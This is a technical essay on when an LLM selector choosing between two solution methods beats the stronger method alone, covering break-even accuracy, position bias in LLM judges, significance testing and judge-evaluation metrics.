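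ChatGPT's reported gains are never worse than the calculated ones, and on four datasets they are better by more than half a point. The difference is largest on SingleOP. With a selection accuracy of 58% against a break-even accuracy of 73%, ChatGPT should have lost 1.3 points there, but its reported score equals the stronger method's. GPT-4 shows the same pattern on ASDiv and SingleOP. Rounding in the published figures can explain a difference of at most about 0.2 points.

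The formula is only a count of questions, so it must hold for every model. The published selection accuracy, headroom and scores in these rows therefore can't all come from the same set of choices. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, and it is impossible to tell from the figures alone which of them is wrong.

Rearranging the formula gives *S* = (gain + *a*)/(*a* + *b*), so a reader can still calculate the selection accuracy from the accuracies of the two methods, the selector and a perfect selector. For ChatGPT, this gives 64% on GSM8K and 57% on the date questions, compared with 60.4% and 53.6% in the paper. If the scores and headrooms are right, ChatGPT was a somewhat better selector than the paper's figures suggest.

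This matters most for the date questions. A selector that is right 57% of the time is still weak, and it gains because the two methods were within a point of each other and disagreed often, so break-even was only 52%. A selector that is right 53.6% of the time and gains 1.1 points would seem to show that almost no skill is needed.

### Improving only the selector

Comparisons between datasets, or between models that write their own candidates, don't isolate the effect of the selector. A stronger model is usually a better selector, but it also makes fewer mistakes, which changes *a* and *b*. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem on GSM8K by changing only the selector, having each model choose with and without explanations.

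Adding explanations raised ChatGPT's selection accuracy from 55.9% to 60.4% and its final score from 81.8% to 82.6%. Because 18.8% of the questions were discordant, the 4.5-point gain in selection accuracy should add 0.85 points to the score, close to the actual increase of 0.8. Whatever raises the ChatGPT scores above the calculated level seems to affect the runs with and without explanations about equally.

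For GPT-4, explanations raised selection accuracy by 2.7 points but the score by only 0.1. GPT-4's two methods were discordant on 5.6% of the questions, so each point of selection accuracy added less than a third as much to its score as to ChatGPT's. As base methods improve, better selection raises the score less, unless the questions get harder too.

Paying for a stronger model than the one that wrote the candidates can make sense if it is used only for selection, since the system calls the selector only when the two answers differ. But the stronger model may do well by solving the problem itself and picking the answer that matches its own. The combination then has to beat the selector model working alone, as well as the stronger of the two base methods.

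### Better than a coin toss, worse than the stronger method

Some studies compare a selector with random choice, which is easier to beat than the stronger method. Random choice has a selection accuracy of 50%, so its score is halfway between those of the two methods. A selector's gain over random choice is (*S* − ½)(*a* + *b*), which is positive if the selector is right more than half the time.

That comparison is fair for a user who doesn't know which method is stronger and would otherwise have to guess, but it is too generous to the selector if the user has tested both. When one method is much stronger, a small labelled sample may be enough to identify it, and this is also when the break-even accuracy is highest.

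*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measures how much of the possible improvement over random choice a selector achieves, where perfect selection would achieve 100%. In a test with two candidates per prompt, having the judge compare the candidates directly raised this share from 21.1% to 61.2%.

When every answer is either right or wrong, a selector with selection accuracy *S* recovers a share 2*S* − 1 of the possible gain over random choice. Recovering 61.2% would therefore correspond to a selection accuracy of about 81%, and recovering 21.1% to about 61%. The better of these selectors would barely have exceeded the 79% needed to break even on Codex's date questions. A selector that recovered half of the possible gain would have a selection accuracy of 75%, and on those questions it would score about one point less than programs alone.

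The same threshold appears in work on teams of AI agents. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) compares a team of different models with a team of copies of the best one, and derives the selector quality below which the mixed team does worse. This threshold is the best model's average quality minus the mixed team's average, divided by the mixed team's best possible quality minus its average. For two candidates that are either right or wrong, it equals (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*), which is the break-even accuracy rescaled so that 0 means random choice and 1 means perfect selection.

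### Proposition 1

The result so far is that a selector that is right less than half the time can't beat the stronger method. Zhao and colleagues state that selection can be "much worse" than a random guess and still improve on both methods. These results are compatible, despite appearing to conflict, because they use different definitions of being right.

Their analysis starts from probabilities instead of counts. For a question *x*, let *R*(*x*) be the weaker method's chance of answering correctly minus the stronger method's chance. It is positive on questions that suit the weaker method and negative on questions that suit the stronger one. Let *ρ*ₓ be the probability that the selector picks whichever method has the better chance on *x*. Proposition 1 gives the error rate of the combination:

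error = error of the stronger method − E[ |*R*(*x*)| (*ρ*ₓ − 1{*R*(*x*) < 0}) ].

E stands for the average over questions, and 1{*R*(*x*) < 0} is 1 when the stronger method has the better chance and 0 otherwise.

The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose the selector picks the weaker method with probability *q*ₓ. Its chance of a correct answer is then (1 − *q*ₓ) times the stronger method's chance plus *q*ₓ times the weaker method's chance. Subtracting the stronger method's chance leaves *q*ₓ*R*(*x*).
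2. If *R*(*x*) is positive or zero, picking the weaker method counts as the right choice, so *q*ₓ = *ρ*ₓ and the gain on that question is |*R*(*x*)|*ρ*ₓ. If *R*(*x*) is negative, picking the weaker method is the wrong choice, so *q*ₓ = 1 − *ρ*ₓ and the gain is −|*R*(*x*)|(1 − *ρ*ₓ).
3. Both cases fit the single expression |*R*(*x*)|(*ρ*ₓ − 1{*R*(*x*) < 0}). Averaging it over all questions gives the gain in accuracy, which is the same as the fall in the error rate.

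With greedy decoding, each method's chance of answering a given question correctly should be either 0 or 1, so *R*(*x*) is 1 on rescue questions, −1 on damage questions and 0 on the rest. The average of |*R*(*x*)|*ρ*ₓ is then *S*(*a* + *b*), the average of the other term is *a*, and the proposition reduces to the gain formula. The proposition also covers methods that solve a question only some of the time.

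### Theorem 1 and a selector that is right 1.5% of the time

Let *ρ* be the unweighted average of *ρ*ₓ over all questions. According to Theorem 1, the combination can have a lower error rate than either method even when *ρ* is arbitrarily close to zero, for some choice of questions, methods and selector.

Theorem 2, in the paper's appendix, is a stronger version that gives a recipe for such cases. It uses *n* equally likely questions. On *T* of them, method 1 has the better chance by a margin *ε*. On the other *n* − *T*, method 2 has the better chance by a margin *β* = *εT*/(*n* − *T*), a value that makes the two methods equally accurate overall. The selector picks method 1 with average probability *λ* on the *T* questions. A small positive number *δ* makes it pick method 2 slightly more often on the others than it would need to for a gain of zero. With *α* = *T*/*n*, the theorem gives

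*ρ* = 1 − *α* + *λ*(2*α* − 1) + *δ*/*n*.

For example, let *n* = 100, *T* = 1, *ε* = 0.99, *δ* = 0.5 and *λ* = 1, which makes *β* = 0.01. The theorem fixes only the differences in accuracy between the methods, so the accuracies in this table are one possible choice.

| Questions | Method 1's chance | Method 2's chance | How often the selector picks the better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 99.5% | 0.5% | Always |
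| The other 99 | 50% | 51% | About 0.5% of the time |

Each method alone has an overall accuracy of 50.495%. The selector picks method 1 on the first question, where it is the better choice, and almost always picks method 1 on the other 99, where it is very slightly the worse choice. Averaged over the 100 questions, the selector makes the better choice 1.5% of the time, since (1 + 0.5)/100 = 0.015.

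Its accuracy is 50.5%, so it beats both methods. The gain is *βδ*/*n*, or 0.005 percentage points, which is one more correct answer in every 20,000 questions. Here the theorem describes a system that nearly always runs method 1 and very occasionally switches to method 2 where that raises accuracy by one percentage point. The theorem also covers the reverse case, in which the selector nearly always picks method 2.

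The 1.5% is low because *ρ* counts every question equally. Picking the worse method on a question where the chances are 50% and 51% lowers *ρ* as much as picking it where they are 99.5% and 0.5%, although the second mistake reduces the chance of a correct answer by 99 times as much. If each question counts in proportion to |*R*(*x*)|, the single important question has half the total weight, and the selector's accuracy is 50.25%.

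That weighted accuracy must exceed one half whenever the combination wins. Let *A* be the average of |*R*(*x*)| over all questions, with questions that don't favour the stronger method counted as zero, and let *B* be the same average for the weaker method. By Proposition 1, the gain is positive only if the weighted accuracy is above *A*/(*A* + *B*). Since *A* − *B* is the gap between the two methods' overall accuracies, *A* is at least as large as *B*, so the threshold is at least one half. The argument is the same as for the break-even accuracy, but with margins instead of counts of questions.

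A selector with a low *ρ* can still gain a lot, though. In the invented test with 18 discordant questions, suppose that the two methods' chances of answering correctly differ by one in a thousand on each of the other 82. A selector that got all 18 discordant questions right and always picked the slightly worse method on the other 82 would have a *ρ* of 18%, but it would gain at least 7.9 of the 8 available points. A builder can therefore learn very little from *ρ*, whether it is high or low, because the choice of method hardly affects the result on most of the questions it counts.

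The experiments don't test the theorem's claim, because Zhao and colleagues report that their selectors beat chance on discordant questions, with accuracies above 50% in all 24 main results. Theorem 1 is correct, but it gives no reason to deploy a selector that picks the wrong candidate on most of these questions.

Their more modest reading of the theory is better supported. They conclude that a weak selector can be enough when the two methods are about equally accurate overall but do well on different questions, and that a stronger selector is needed when one method is much more accurate than the other. The gain formula leads to the same advice and also gives the selector accuracy to aim for.

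### What Proposition 1 leaves out

The first step of the proof multiplies the chance of picking a method by that method's average chance of being correct on the question. When solutions vary from run to run, this is valid only if the pick doesn't depend on which solution the method happened to write. But a selector is shown the solutions so that its pick will depend on them.

Suppose a method solves a certain question 60% of the time, and a system samples it twice independently. Both samples are right 36% of the time, both are wrong 16%, and exactly one is right the remaining 48%. A selector that picks the correct sample in three-quarters of those mixed cases reaches 36 + 36 = 72%, 12 points more than a single sample. Proposition 1, however, gives a gain of zero for any selector here, because both samples come from the same method and *R*(*x*) is therefore zero.

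The counting formula still applies here. Each sample is the only correct one 24% of the time, so *a* and *b* are both 24%, the break-even accuracy is 50%, and the gain is 0.75 × 48 − 24 = 12 points. In practice, selectors do achieve gains by choosing among samples from one model.

*When Agents Disagree* similarly assumes that a team of identical models gives a selector nothing to choose among, because all the candidates come from the same distribution. But one draw from a distribution can be right when another is wrong. If a selector can also improve a team of identical models, a mixed team has to meet a higher threshold than the paper's.

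Zhao and colleagues used greedy decoding for their main results, where the assumption does little harm. They also used Proposition 1 to argue against combining two similar methods, because |*R*(*x*)| would be small. But this argument can overlook a large possible gain. When they paired ChatGPT's solutions in words at temperature 0 with its solutions in words at temperature 0.1, a perfect selector would have gained 7.5 points on GSM8K, not far below the 8.6 points available from pairing words with programs.

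ChatGPT gained nothing from that pair because it picked correctly on only 52.2% of the discordant questions, and break-even was about 55%. The two sets of solutions differed often enough that a more accurate selector could have improved the results. A builder should count damage and rescue questions on the candidates the system actually produces, since two methods that are equally likely to be right on every question can still produce many of both.

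## Measuring selection accuracy and the selector's leanings

The break-even accuracy differs for every pair of methods, so a builder has to work it out using questions with known answers. The builder can use the same questions to measure how often the selector is right and whether it favours one method or one position in the prompt. These tendencies matter because a selector can score well just by favouring the stronger method.

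### What to record

The cheapest steps come first.

1. Run both base methods on the labelled questions and count the damage and rescue questions.
2. Divide the damage questions by all the discordant ones. The result is the break-even accuracy, which the fixed rule "always return the stronger method's answer" would score, so compare the selector with it and not with 50%.
3. Run the selector on every question where the two answers differ, once with each solution listed first. Store the method it picked, the position of that method in the prompt, and whether the pick was right.
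4. Calculate the selector's accuracy separately for damage questions and rescue questions.
5. Count the questions that the selector gets right and the stronger method gets wrong, and the reverse, and test whether the difference could be chance.

The first two steps need no selector calls and may show that a selector is hardly worth building. On SingleEQ, for example, GPT-4's headroom was 0.6 points, or 3 questions out of 508.

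### Accuracy on damage and rescue questions

Let *d* be the selector's accuracy on damage questions and *r* its accuracy on rescue questions. In the invented test with 10 damage and 8 rescue questions, a selector could make 12 correct picks in several ways.

| | Damage questions right | Rescue questions right | *d* + *r* − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector 1 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |
| Selector 2 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 8 | 0.30 |
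| Selector 3 | 4 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 0.40 |

All three have a selection accuracy of 67% and gain 2 points, but their results would differ widely on other questions. Suppose a new batch also has 18 discordant questions, and the first method alone solves 4 of them while the second alone solves the other 14. If *d* and *r* stay the same for each selector, Selector 1 would get 7.5 of the 18 right on average, Selector 2 about 10 and Selector 3 about 16. Always picking the second method would get 14 right, so only Selector 3 would still be worth using.

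The last column, *d* + *r* − 1, is called Youden's J and measures how well the selector discriminates between solutions after its preference for a method cancels out. A selector that picks the stronger method on 70% of questions, regardless of what the solutions contain, has a *d* of 70% and an *r* of 30%, so its J is 0. The same is true for any other percentage, including the fixed rule's 100%. A perfect selector has a J of 1.

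With *a* and *b* again standing for the shares of damage and rescue questions, the gain over the stronger method is

gain = *br* − *a*(1 − *d*) = *b*J − (*a* − *b*)(1 − *d*).

The second form separates skill from leaning. The selector's net gain is its J times the headroom, minus the product of the accuracy gap between the two methods and the share of damage questions it gets wrong. If the methods are equally accurate, the subtracted term is zero and leaning doesn't matter. When the gap is wide, a selector that leans towards the stronger method loses much less than an equally skilled one that leans towards the weaker one.

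### The 2023 test of option order

Zhao and colleagues ran their GSM8K experiment with the options in both orders. They report how often each selector picked each method on discordant questions. They don't report *d* and *r*, but a reader can calculate both from what they do report.

When the solution in words was listed first, GPT-4 chose correctly on 72.6% of its 74 discordant questions, or about 54, and chose words on 60.3%, or about 45. About 41 of the 74 were damage questions, where only the solution in words was right, and about 33 were rescue questions, where only the other solution was right. The 54 correct picks are the damage and rescue questions it got right. The 45 picks of words are the damage questions it got right plus the rescue questions it got wrong. Adding the two totals gives 99, which counts the correct damage questions twice and all 33 rescue questions once. Subtracting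 33 and halving the result gives about 33 correct damage questions, which leaves about 21 correct rescue questions.

The table repeats the calculation for all three models. Programs were the stronger method for Codex, and words for the other two.

| Selector and order | Picked words | Damage accuracy | Rescue accuracy | J | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, words first | 71.9% | 38% | 89% | 0.27 | −1.6 |
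| Codex, program first | 17.3% | 96% | 39% | 0.35 | +3.2 |
| ChatGPT, words first | 89.9% | 96% | 18% | 0.14 | +1.8 |
| ChatGPT, program first | 79.7% | 82% | 23% | 0.04 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4, words first | 60.3% | 80% | 64% | 0.43 | +1.0 |
| GPT-4, program first | 53.4% | 65% | 61% | 0.26 | +0.5 |

ChatGPT's selection accuracy of 60.4% came mostly from a preference for solutions in words. It chose correctly on nearly all the questions that only the solution in words got right, but on fewer than one in five of those that only the program got right. Always choosing words would have scored 54%. ChatGPT's published figures are slightly inconsistent, so its rows are approximate, but the pattern is the same with the 64% selection accuracy that fits its final score, which would give 99% and 21% for the two groups. GPT-4, by contrast, made real use of both methods.

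Codex's main weakness was a bias toward the first option. Averaged over the two orders, it picked that option 77% of the time, compared with 55% for ChatGPT and 53% for GPT-4. Its result was a loss of 1.6 points with words first and a gain of 3.2 with the program first, although its J changed only from 0.27 to 0.35. With words first, it gave up 62% of the damage questions. Because programs were 7.1 points more accurate than words, this lowered its result by about 4.4 points, compared with 0.3 points when the program came first.

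All three models gained more when the stronger method was listed first, partly because a bias towards the first option then favours the stronger method. The paper's main results use that order for each model. With a random order, the expected gains would have been about 0.8 points for Codex, 1.3 for ChatGPT and 0.75 for GPT-4.

### Position bias in later models

The models of 2023 commonly favoured the first option, but later judges differ in how strongly they lean and in which direction. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, three models judged 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite contradicted itself on 25.3% of pairs, Qwen3-4B on 44.4% and Llama3-8B on 76.2%. Random verdicts would contradict each other on half the pairs, so Llama3-8B's verdicts must have depended heavily on the order.

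*BayesJudge* (2026) examined which position judges favoured when comparing summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 pairs of verdicts that changed with the order. It chose the second summary both times in 794 of those pairs and the first both times in one. GPT-4o-mini had 329 such pairs and also strongly favoured the second position. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 and favoured it much less strongly. However, *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that on a task with two possible explanations for an event, changed verdicts favoured the first option for 22 judges and the second for 7.

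Similar differences appear when a judge picks a score from a list. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) rotated the five scores on a marking scale so that each appeared equally often in every position. An unbiased judge would pick each position 20% of the time. On two datasets with human ratings, GPT-OSS-20B picked the first position 26–28% of the time and Gemma-3-27B picked the last 29–31%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B chose almost evenly. Since the prompts were identical, the difference in which position was favoured must come from the model. Listing the stronger method first because Codex favoured the first option could therefore make selection worse with a model that favours the second.

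The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest when the two candidates are close in quality. Position can also decide the choice on a discordant question, where only one of the two answers is right, because both may look equally good to a selector that has missed the error.

Some verdicts change even when the order stays the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges running at temperature 1.0 changed about 14% of their verdicts when they repeated the same comparison. On one reasoning task, GPT-4.1-mini changed 56% of its verdicts. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) repeated each comparison ten times in each order and found rates of 6–8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 3% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A test that runs each order only once can't separate this noise from position bias. Repeating one order on a sample of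 questions measures the noise, which can then be compared with the effect of the swap.

### Remedies for position bias

The simplest remedy is to test both orders on labelled questions and keep the better one. This adds no computation when the selector runs, but the selector still favours one position, and the chosen order may no longer be the better one if the questions change. Randomising the order stops position from favouring either method overall, but it doesn't make any single pick more reliable.

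Running the selector in both orders doubles the number of calls on questions where the answers differ. If the selector gives probabilities, the system can average the two results. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tried this with 18 judges on 1,850 pairs. After correction for the number of judges, only Gemini 3 Flash improved significantly. It gained 6.1 points on a held-out set of hard pairs, where it often reversed its verdict despite high confidence. Qwen3.6's measured accuracy fell significantly, but only because some of its outputs in the swapped order were invalid and the researchers counted those pairs as errors.

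Xu and colleagues also found that averaging over orders brought scores closer to human ratings mainly for strongly biased judges. Random orders worked about as well as a balanced set. For the judges that benefited, averaging over three orders gave roughly two-thirds of the improvement from ten. Their task had five options instead of two, but both studies suggest measuring the bias before using extra compute to remove it.

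A third option is to abstain when the two orders give different verdicts. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs in which one response is objectively correct. The verdict in the original order was right on 60–69% of the pairs where swapping the responses didn't change the verdict, and on 47–51% of those where it did. The second figure is almost bound to be near half, because exactly one of the two orders gives the right answer when a verdict reverses. The first figure is more useful because it shows that the judges were still wrong on 31–40% of the pairs where their verdicts were consistent.

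A verdict that reverses when the order is swapped carries almost no information, so the system can return the stronger method's answer in those cases and switch to the weaker method only if the selector picks it in both orders. The 2023 figures allow a rough estimate of how this rule would have worked for Codex. On rescue questions, Codex picked words 89% of the time when they came first and 39% when they came second, so it must have picked them in both orders on between 28% and 39% of those questions. On damage questions, it picked words in both orders at most 4% of the time. The rule would therefore have gained between 2 and 4 points, compared with about 0.8 for a random order. For GPT-4, the same calculation gives a gain of between 0 and 1.5 points, so we can't tell whether the second call would have improved accuracy.

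The linear probes in *Will the Judge Flip?* predicted reversals from a model's internal activity during a single judgment. This could make the second call unnecessary, but it requires access to the model's internals. *DIAL* (2026) cites work that reduces position bias through training. Either approach is a lot of effort for a selector used only when two answers differ.

Some papers account for the effect of order by changing how they measure accuracy. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) uses *consistent accuracy*, which counts a judge as right only if it picks the better response in both orders. A judge that guessed independently each time would score 25%, and one that always picked the first option would score 0%. Consistent accuracy is a strict test of a judge, but it shouldn't be used in the gain formula, because a working system must still return an answer when the judge's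 choice changes with the order.

### How many questions a test needs

A large test can contain surprisingly little evidence about selection accuracy. Of GSM8K's 1,319 questions, only about 74 were discordant for GPT-4's two methods. The standard error of a selection accuracy *S* measured on *m* discordant questions is

√(*S*(1 − *S*)/*m*).

For GPT-4, the standard error is √(0.726 × 0.274/74), or about 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 83%, so the selector could be mediocre or good. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either side would take about 300 discordant questions, or about 5,500 questions in total at the same rate of discordance.

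Splitting the accuracy makes each part less certain. GPT-4's 80% on damage questions has a standard error of about 6 points, and its 64% on rescue questions has a standard error of about 8 points. Its J of 0.43 has a standard error of about 0.10, so the difference between its J in the two orders, 0.43 and 0.26, could well be due to chance.

Labelling can take less work than these numbers would imply. A builder can run both methods on a large set of unlabelled questions and find correct answers only for those where the methods differ. This is enough to count damage and rescue questions, see which method is stronger, and measure the selector, but not to calculate either method's overall accuracy. Harder questions also help, as long as they resemble those the system will receive, because strong methods disagree on them more often.

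### McNemar's test

McNemar's test (1947) is the standard way to check whether the selector beats the stronger method. It compares their results question by question. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains the test in terms of fixes and breaks. For a selector, a fix is a rescue question it gets right, and a break is a damage question it gets wrong. On every other question, the selector and the stronger method are both right or both wrong.

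If the selector were no better than the stronger method, each of these changes would be equally likely to be a fix or a break, like a coin toss. With *f* fixes and *k* breaks, the exact two-sided p-value, as *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gives it, is

*p* = min{1, 2 Pr[Binomial(*f* + *k*, ½) ≤ min(*f*, *k*)]}.

The paper on repairing specifications has an example with 20 questions, 8 fixes and 1 break, so accuracy rises by 7/20, or 35 percentage points. The chance of one break or fewer in nine fair tosses is 10/512, and doubling it gives a p-value of 0.04. The p-value does not depend on the 11 questions without a change.

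GPT-4's selector made about 21 fixes and 8 breaks on GSM8K, which matches its 13 extra correct answers. The p-value is about 0.02, so the gain is probably real. A test that treated 94.6% and 95.6% as results from two separate sets of questions would give a p-value of about 0.23 and fail to detect the gain. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which used McNemar's test to compare two language models, explains that pairing removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others.

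Pairing matters even more for ChatGPT. ChatGPT and the fixed rule made the same pick on about nine discordant questions in ten, so most of the uncertainty affects both equally. ChatGPT recognised few of the questions that needed a program, but when it switched to the program, it made about 20 fixes and 5 breaks, for a p-value of about 0.004. Without pairing, the gain would look doubtful, because ChatGPT's selection accuracy of 60.4% has a 95% interval from about 54% to 67%, and the fixed rule's 54% is at the bottom of that interval.

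With the program first, Codex made about 52 fixes and 10 breaks, so its gain is almost certainly not due to chance. With words first, it made more than a hundred of each, and its loss of 1.6 points could be due to chance.

A builder can also estimate in advance what a test could detect. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark for systems that route requests, gives an approximation for the smallest difference that a paired test will detect 80% of the time at a significance level of 0.01:

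3.42 × √(*q*/*n*).

Here *n* is the number of questions, and *q* is the share that exactly one of the two systems answers correctly. For GPT-4's selector and the stronger method, *q* is the share of fixes and breaks, which is 29 out of 1,319, or 2.2%. The formula then gives 1.4 points. GSM8K was therefore too small to detect a gain of 1 point reliably at that level. Doing so would have taken about 2,600 questions.

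Trying several prompts, orders and models and keeping the best makes a lucky result more likely. *PolyRoute* compared 78 pairs of systems and found 55 significant differences at the 0.01 level, of which 48 remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Testing the final selector on questions that weren't used to choose it avoids the problem.

### Why a good correlation can hide bad choices

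Many teams check a judge by correlating its scores on a large set of answers with trusted reference scores. Landesberg tested whether a judge with a decent correlation can also choose well. The test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. Each prompt had four candidate answers from Llama models. A judge, which the paper identifies as GPT-5, scored each candidate separately from 0 to 100. The system then picked the highest-scoring one and broke ties at random.

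Over all the answers, the correlation with the reference scores was 0.47. To measure the choices themselves, Landesberg used the share of the possible gain over random choice, called the *recovery rate*:

recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best candidate − random pick).

Each term is a reference score averaged over all prompts. This judge recovered 21.0%. It picked the best of four candidates 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

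The correlation is misleading because it mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt. A judge that gave 90 to all four answers to an easy question and 40 to all four answers to a hard one could have a high correlation and still be useless for choosing among the answers to either question. In Landesberg's data, 81% of the variation in the reference scores was between prompts. The *within-prompt correlation* removes this variation by subtracting each prompt's average from its scores before correlating them, and it was only 0.27.

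Ties also made selection worse. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave two answers to the same prompt the same score 66.5% of the time. Landesberg gives an example with candidates worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If all four tie, the system picks at random and gets 0.74 on average. In an idealised model with normally distributed scores and no ties, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation, so it would be 27% here. Actual recovery was 21%, and ties are a likely reason for the gap.

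Easy comparisons can also make a judge look better than it is. Adding a deliberately bad answer to each prompt raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the original four answers. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) examined a small public sample from the same project. The judge's scores tied on 12 of 14 pairs in which the same model had written both answers with the same prompt, but on only 2 of 20 pairs with a deliberately bad answer. A test for a selector should therefore use the candidates that its base methods produce.

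### What side-by-side comparison recovered

To find out how much the ties mattered, Landesberg had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of answers directly. This raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2% and cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% of the pairs. GPT-5 could often tell which answer was better even when it had given both the same score. Among the 3,662 pairs where its separate scores had tied but the reference scores had not, it nearly always picked one answer when comparing them directly, and that pick was right 78.5% of the time.

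The 61.2% is somewhat inflated, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer. Accuracy was 66.3% when the reference scores were close and 94.1% when they were far apart. The improvement also did not carry over to a stricter test with four candidates, in which the judge compared every pair. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12.3% with pairwise comparison and 26.2% with separate scores. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 68.6% with pairwise comparison and 79.8% with separate scores.

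### What the reference scores are

Landesberg took the reference scores from an earlier project without relabelling them. In that project, described in Landesberg and Narayan's *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), GPT-5 rated the quality of each response from 0 to 100 at temperature 1.0. The scores are neither human votes nor checks of whether an answer is correct. Sood also reports that GPT-5 supplied the reference labels in the public sample.

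This makes the 21% hard to interpret. Landesberg names the same version of GPT-5 as the judge, so the result may partly measure how much GPT-5 disagrees with itself under different settings. In the earlier project, the judge was the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano. Whichever model was the judge, the result measures how well one set of model scores predicts another, so it can't be used to estimate how often GPT-5 picks the correct solution.

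The gap between overall and within-prompt correlation doesn't depend on that one judge. Landesberg tested five others on about 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

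The overall correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation in every case. GPT-5.2 may lead partly because it is closely related to the model that produced the reference scores.

A smaller test, closer to choosing between solutions, used 512 mathematics problems with 32 candidates each, labelled correct or incorrect. The overall correlation was 0.38 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.30. The two were closer together this time because most of the variation was between answers to the same problem, but the judge still recovered only 30% of the possible gain.

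## Whether the selector finds the error

Selection accuracy is the share of picks that are correct, whatever the reason for them. A selector may pick the correct solution because it found the error in the other one, because it solved the problem again and got the same answer, or just because it preferred the layout. The reason matters when the questions change, because a preference for neat layout can lead the selector to pick a wrong solution that is neater than the correct one.

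Researchers separately test three abilities involved in finding a mistake. *Choosing* means saying which of two solutions is right. *Judging* means saying whether a single solution is right. *Locating* means naming the first wrong step in a solution, or saying that there isn't one. A random guess is right half the time when choosing, but only about one time in ten when locating the first wrong step in a ten-step solution.

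A model that judges solutions one at a time can also be used to choose between a right solution and a wrong one. The model accepts or rejects each candidate, and the system picks the accepted one, or picks at random if both verdicts are the same. If the model accepts a share *t* of right solutions and rejects a share *u* of wrong ones, the selection accuracy is (*t* + *u*)/2. This average is the *balanced accuracy* reported in benchmarks, so a published figure gives a rough idea of how well a model would choose between solutions like those in the benchmark.

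### The 2023 explanation test

Zhao and colleagues ran their GSM8K selectors with and without explanations. The last column converts the change into discordant questions.

| Selector | Selection accuracy without explanations | With explanations | Change in correct picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 74.9% | 74.2% | 2 or 3 fewer out of 357 |
| ChatGPT | 55.9% | 60.4% | 11 more out of 248 |
| GPT-4 | 69.9% | 72.6% | 2 more out of 74 |

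Only ChatGPT's change is large enough to discuss, and it could be due to chance. By McNemar's test, a net gain of 11 is significant at the 5% level only if about 25 picks or fewer changed between the two runs. The paper doesn't report how many changed.

If the gain is real, it must come from the explanations in the exemplars, because ChatGPT wrote its own explanation only after choosing. A sentence explaining that a program adds where it should multiply may help a weaker model recognize what kind of error to look for. The test can't show that ChatGPT then found such an error in the new problem, or that its explanation was the reason for its choice.

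Comparing the explanation with the actual mistake gives better evidence. In one problem that Zhao and colleagues print, Courtney says that 48 people attended a concert, and Kelly says that this overstates the number by 20%. The task is to find how many attended if Kelly is right. The solution in words subtracted 9.6, which is 20% of 48, to get 38.4 and rounded to 38. The program divided 48 by 1.2 and returned 40, which is correct because 40 plus 20% is 48.

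ChatGPT and GPT-4 both chose the program. GPT-4 explained that the solution in words subtracted the percentage from the reported number, which is the real mistake. ChatGPT objected to the rounding. Rounding doesn't explain the wrong answer, because without it the answer would have been 38.4, which is still wrong. It also doesn't distinguish the two solutions, because the program's last line converts its result to a whole number too.

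A builder can check any selector's explanations the same way, by correcting the step the selector names, redoing the steps after it, and seeing whether the answer is then correct.

### Benchmarks for locating errors

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) uses 2,186 solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for simple tasks such as sorting words and multi-step arithmetic. People without special training agreed almost perfectly on where the first mistake was. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, correctly located the first mistake or reported that there was none in only 52.9% of the solutions.

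Correcting mistakes was easier than finding them. When Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the location of a mistake and had it rewrite the solution from there, it fixed between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, and changed at most 11% of the right answers to wrong ones. Rewriting from a random step fixed only 5–22% of the wrong answers. A selector chooses between solutions that already exist, so it depends on finding mistakes rather than correcting them, and finding them is the ability the researchers found to be weak.

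Models soon improved at this task. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested them on 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems. Its score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one, so a model that calls every solution correct scores zero. GPT-4o averaged 61.9, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, averaged 87.9. Both models did worse on harder problems. GPT-4o's score fell from 79.2 on GSM8K to 53.5 on the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH, and o1-mini's fell from 93.2 to 82.4.

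One of these solutions relied on the false rule that cos *θ* equals cos(180° − *θ*). QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, tried 30° and found that the two sides had opposite signs. A model that must answer immediately can't run a test like that, which may be one reason why thinking first helps judges so much.

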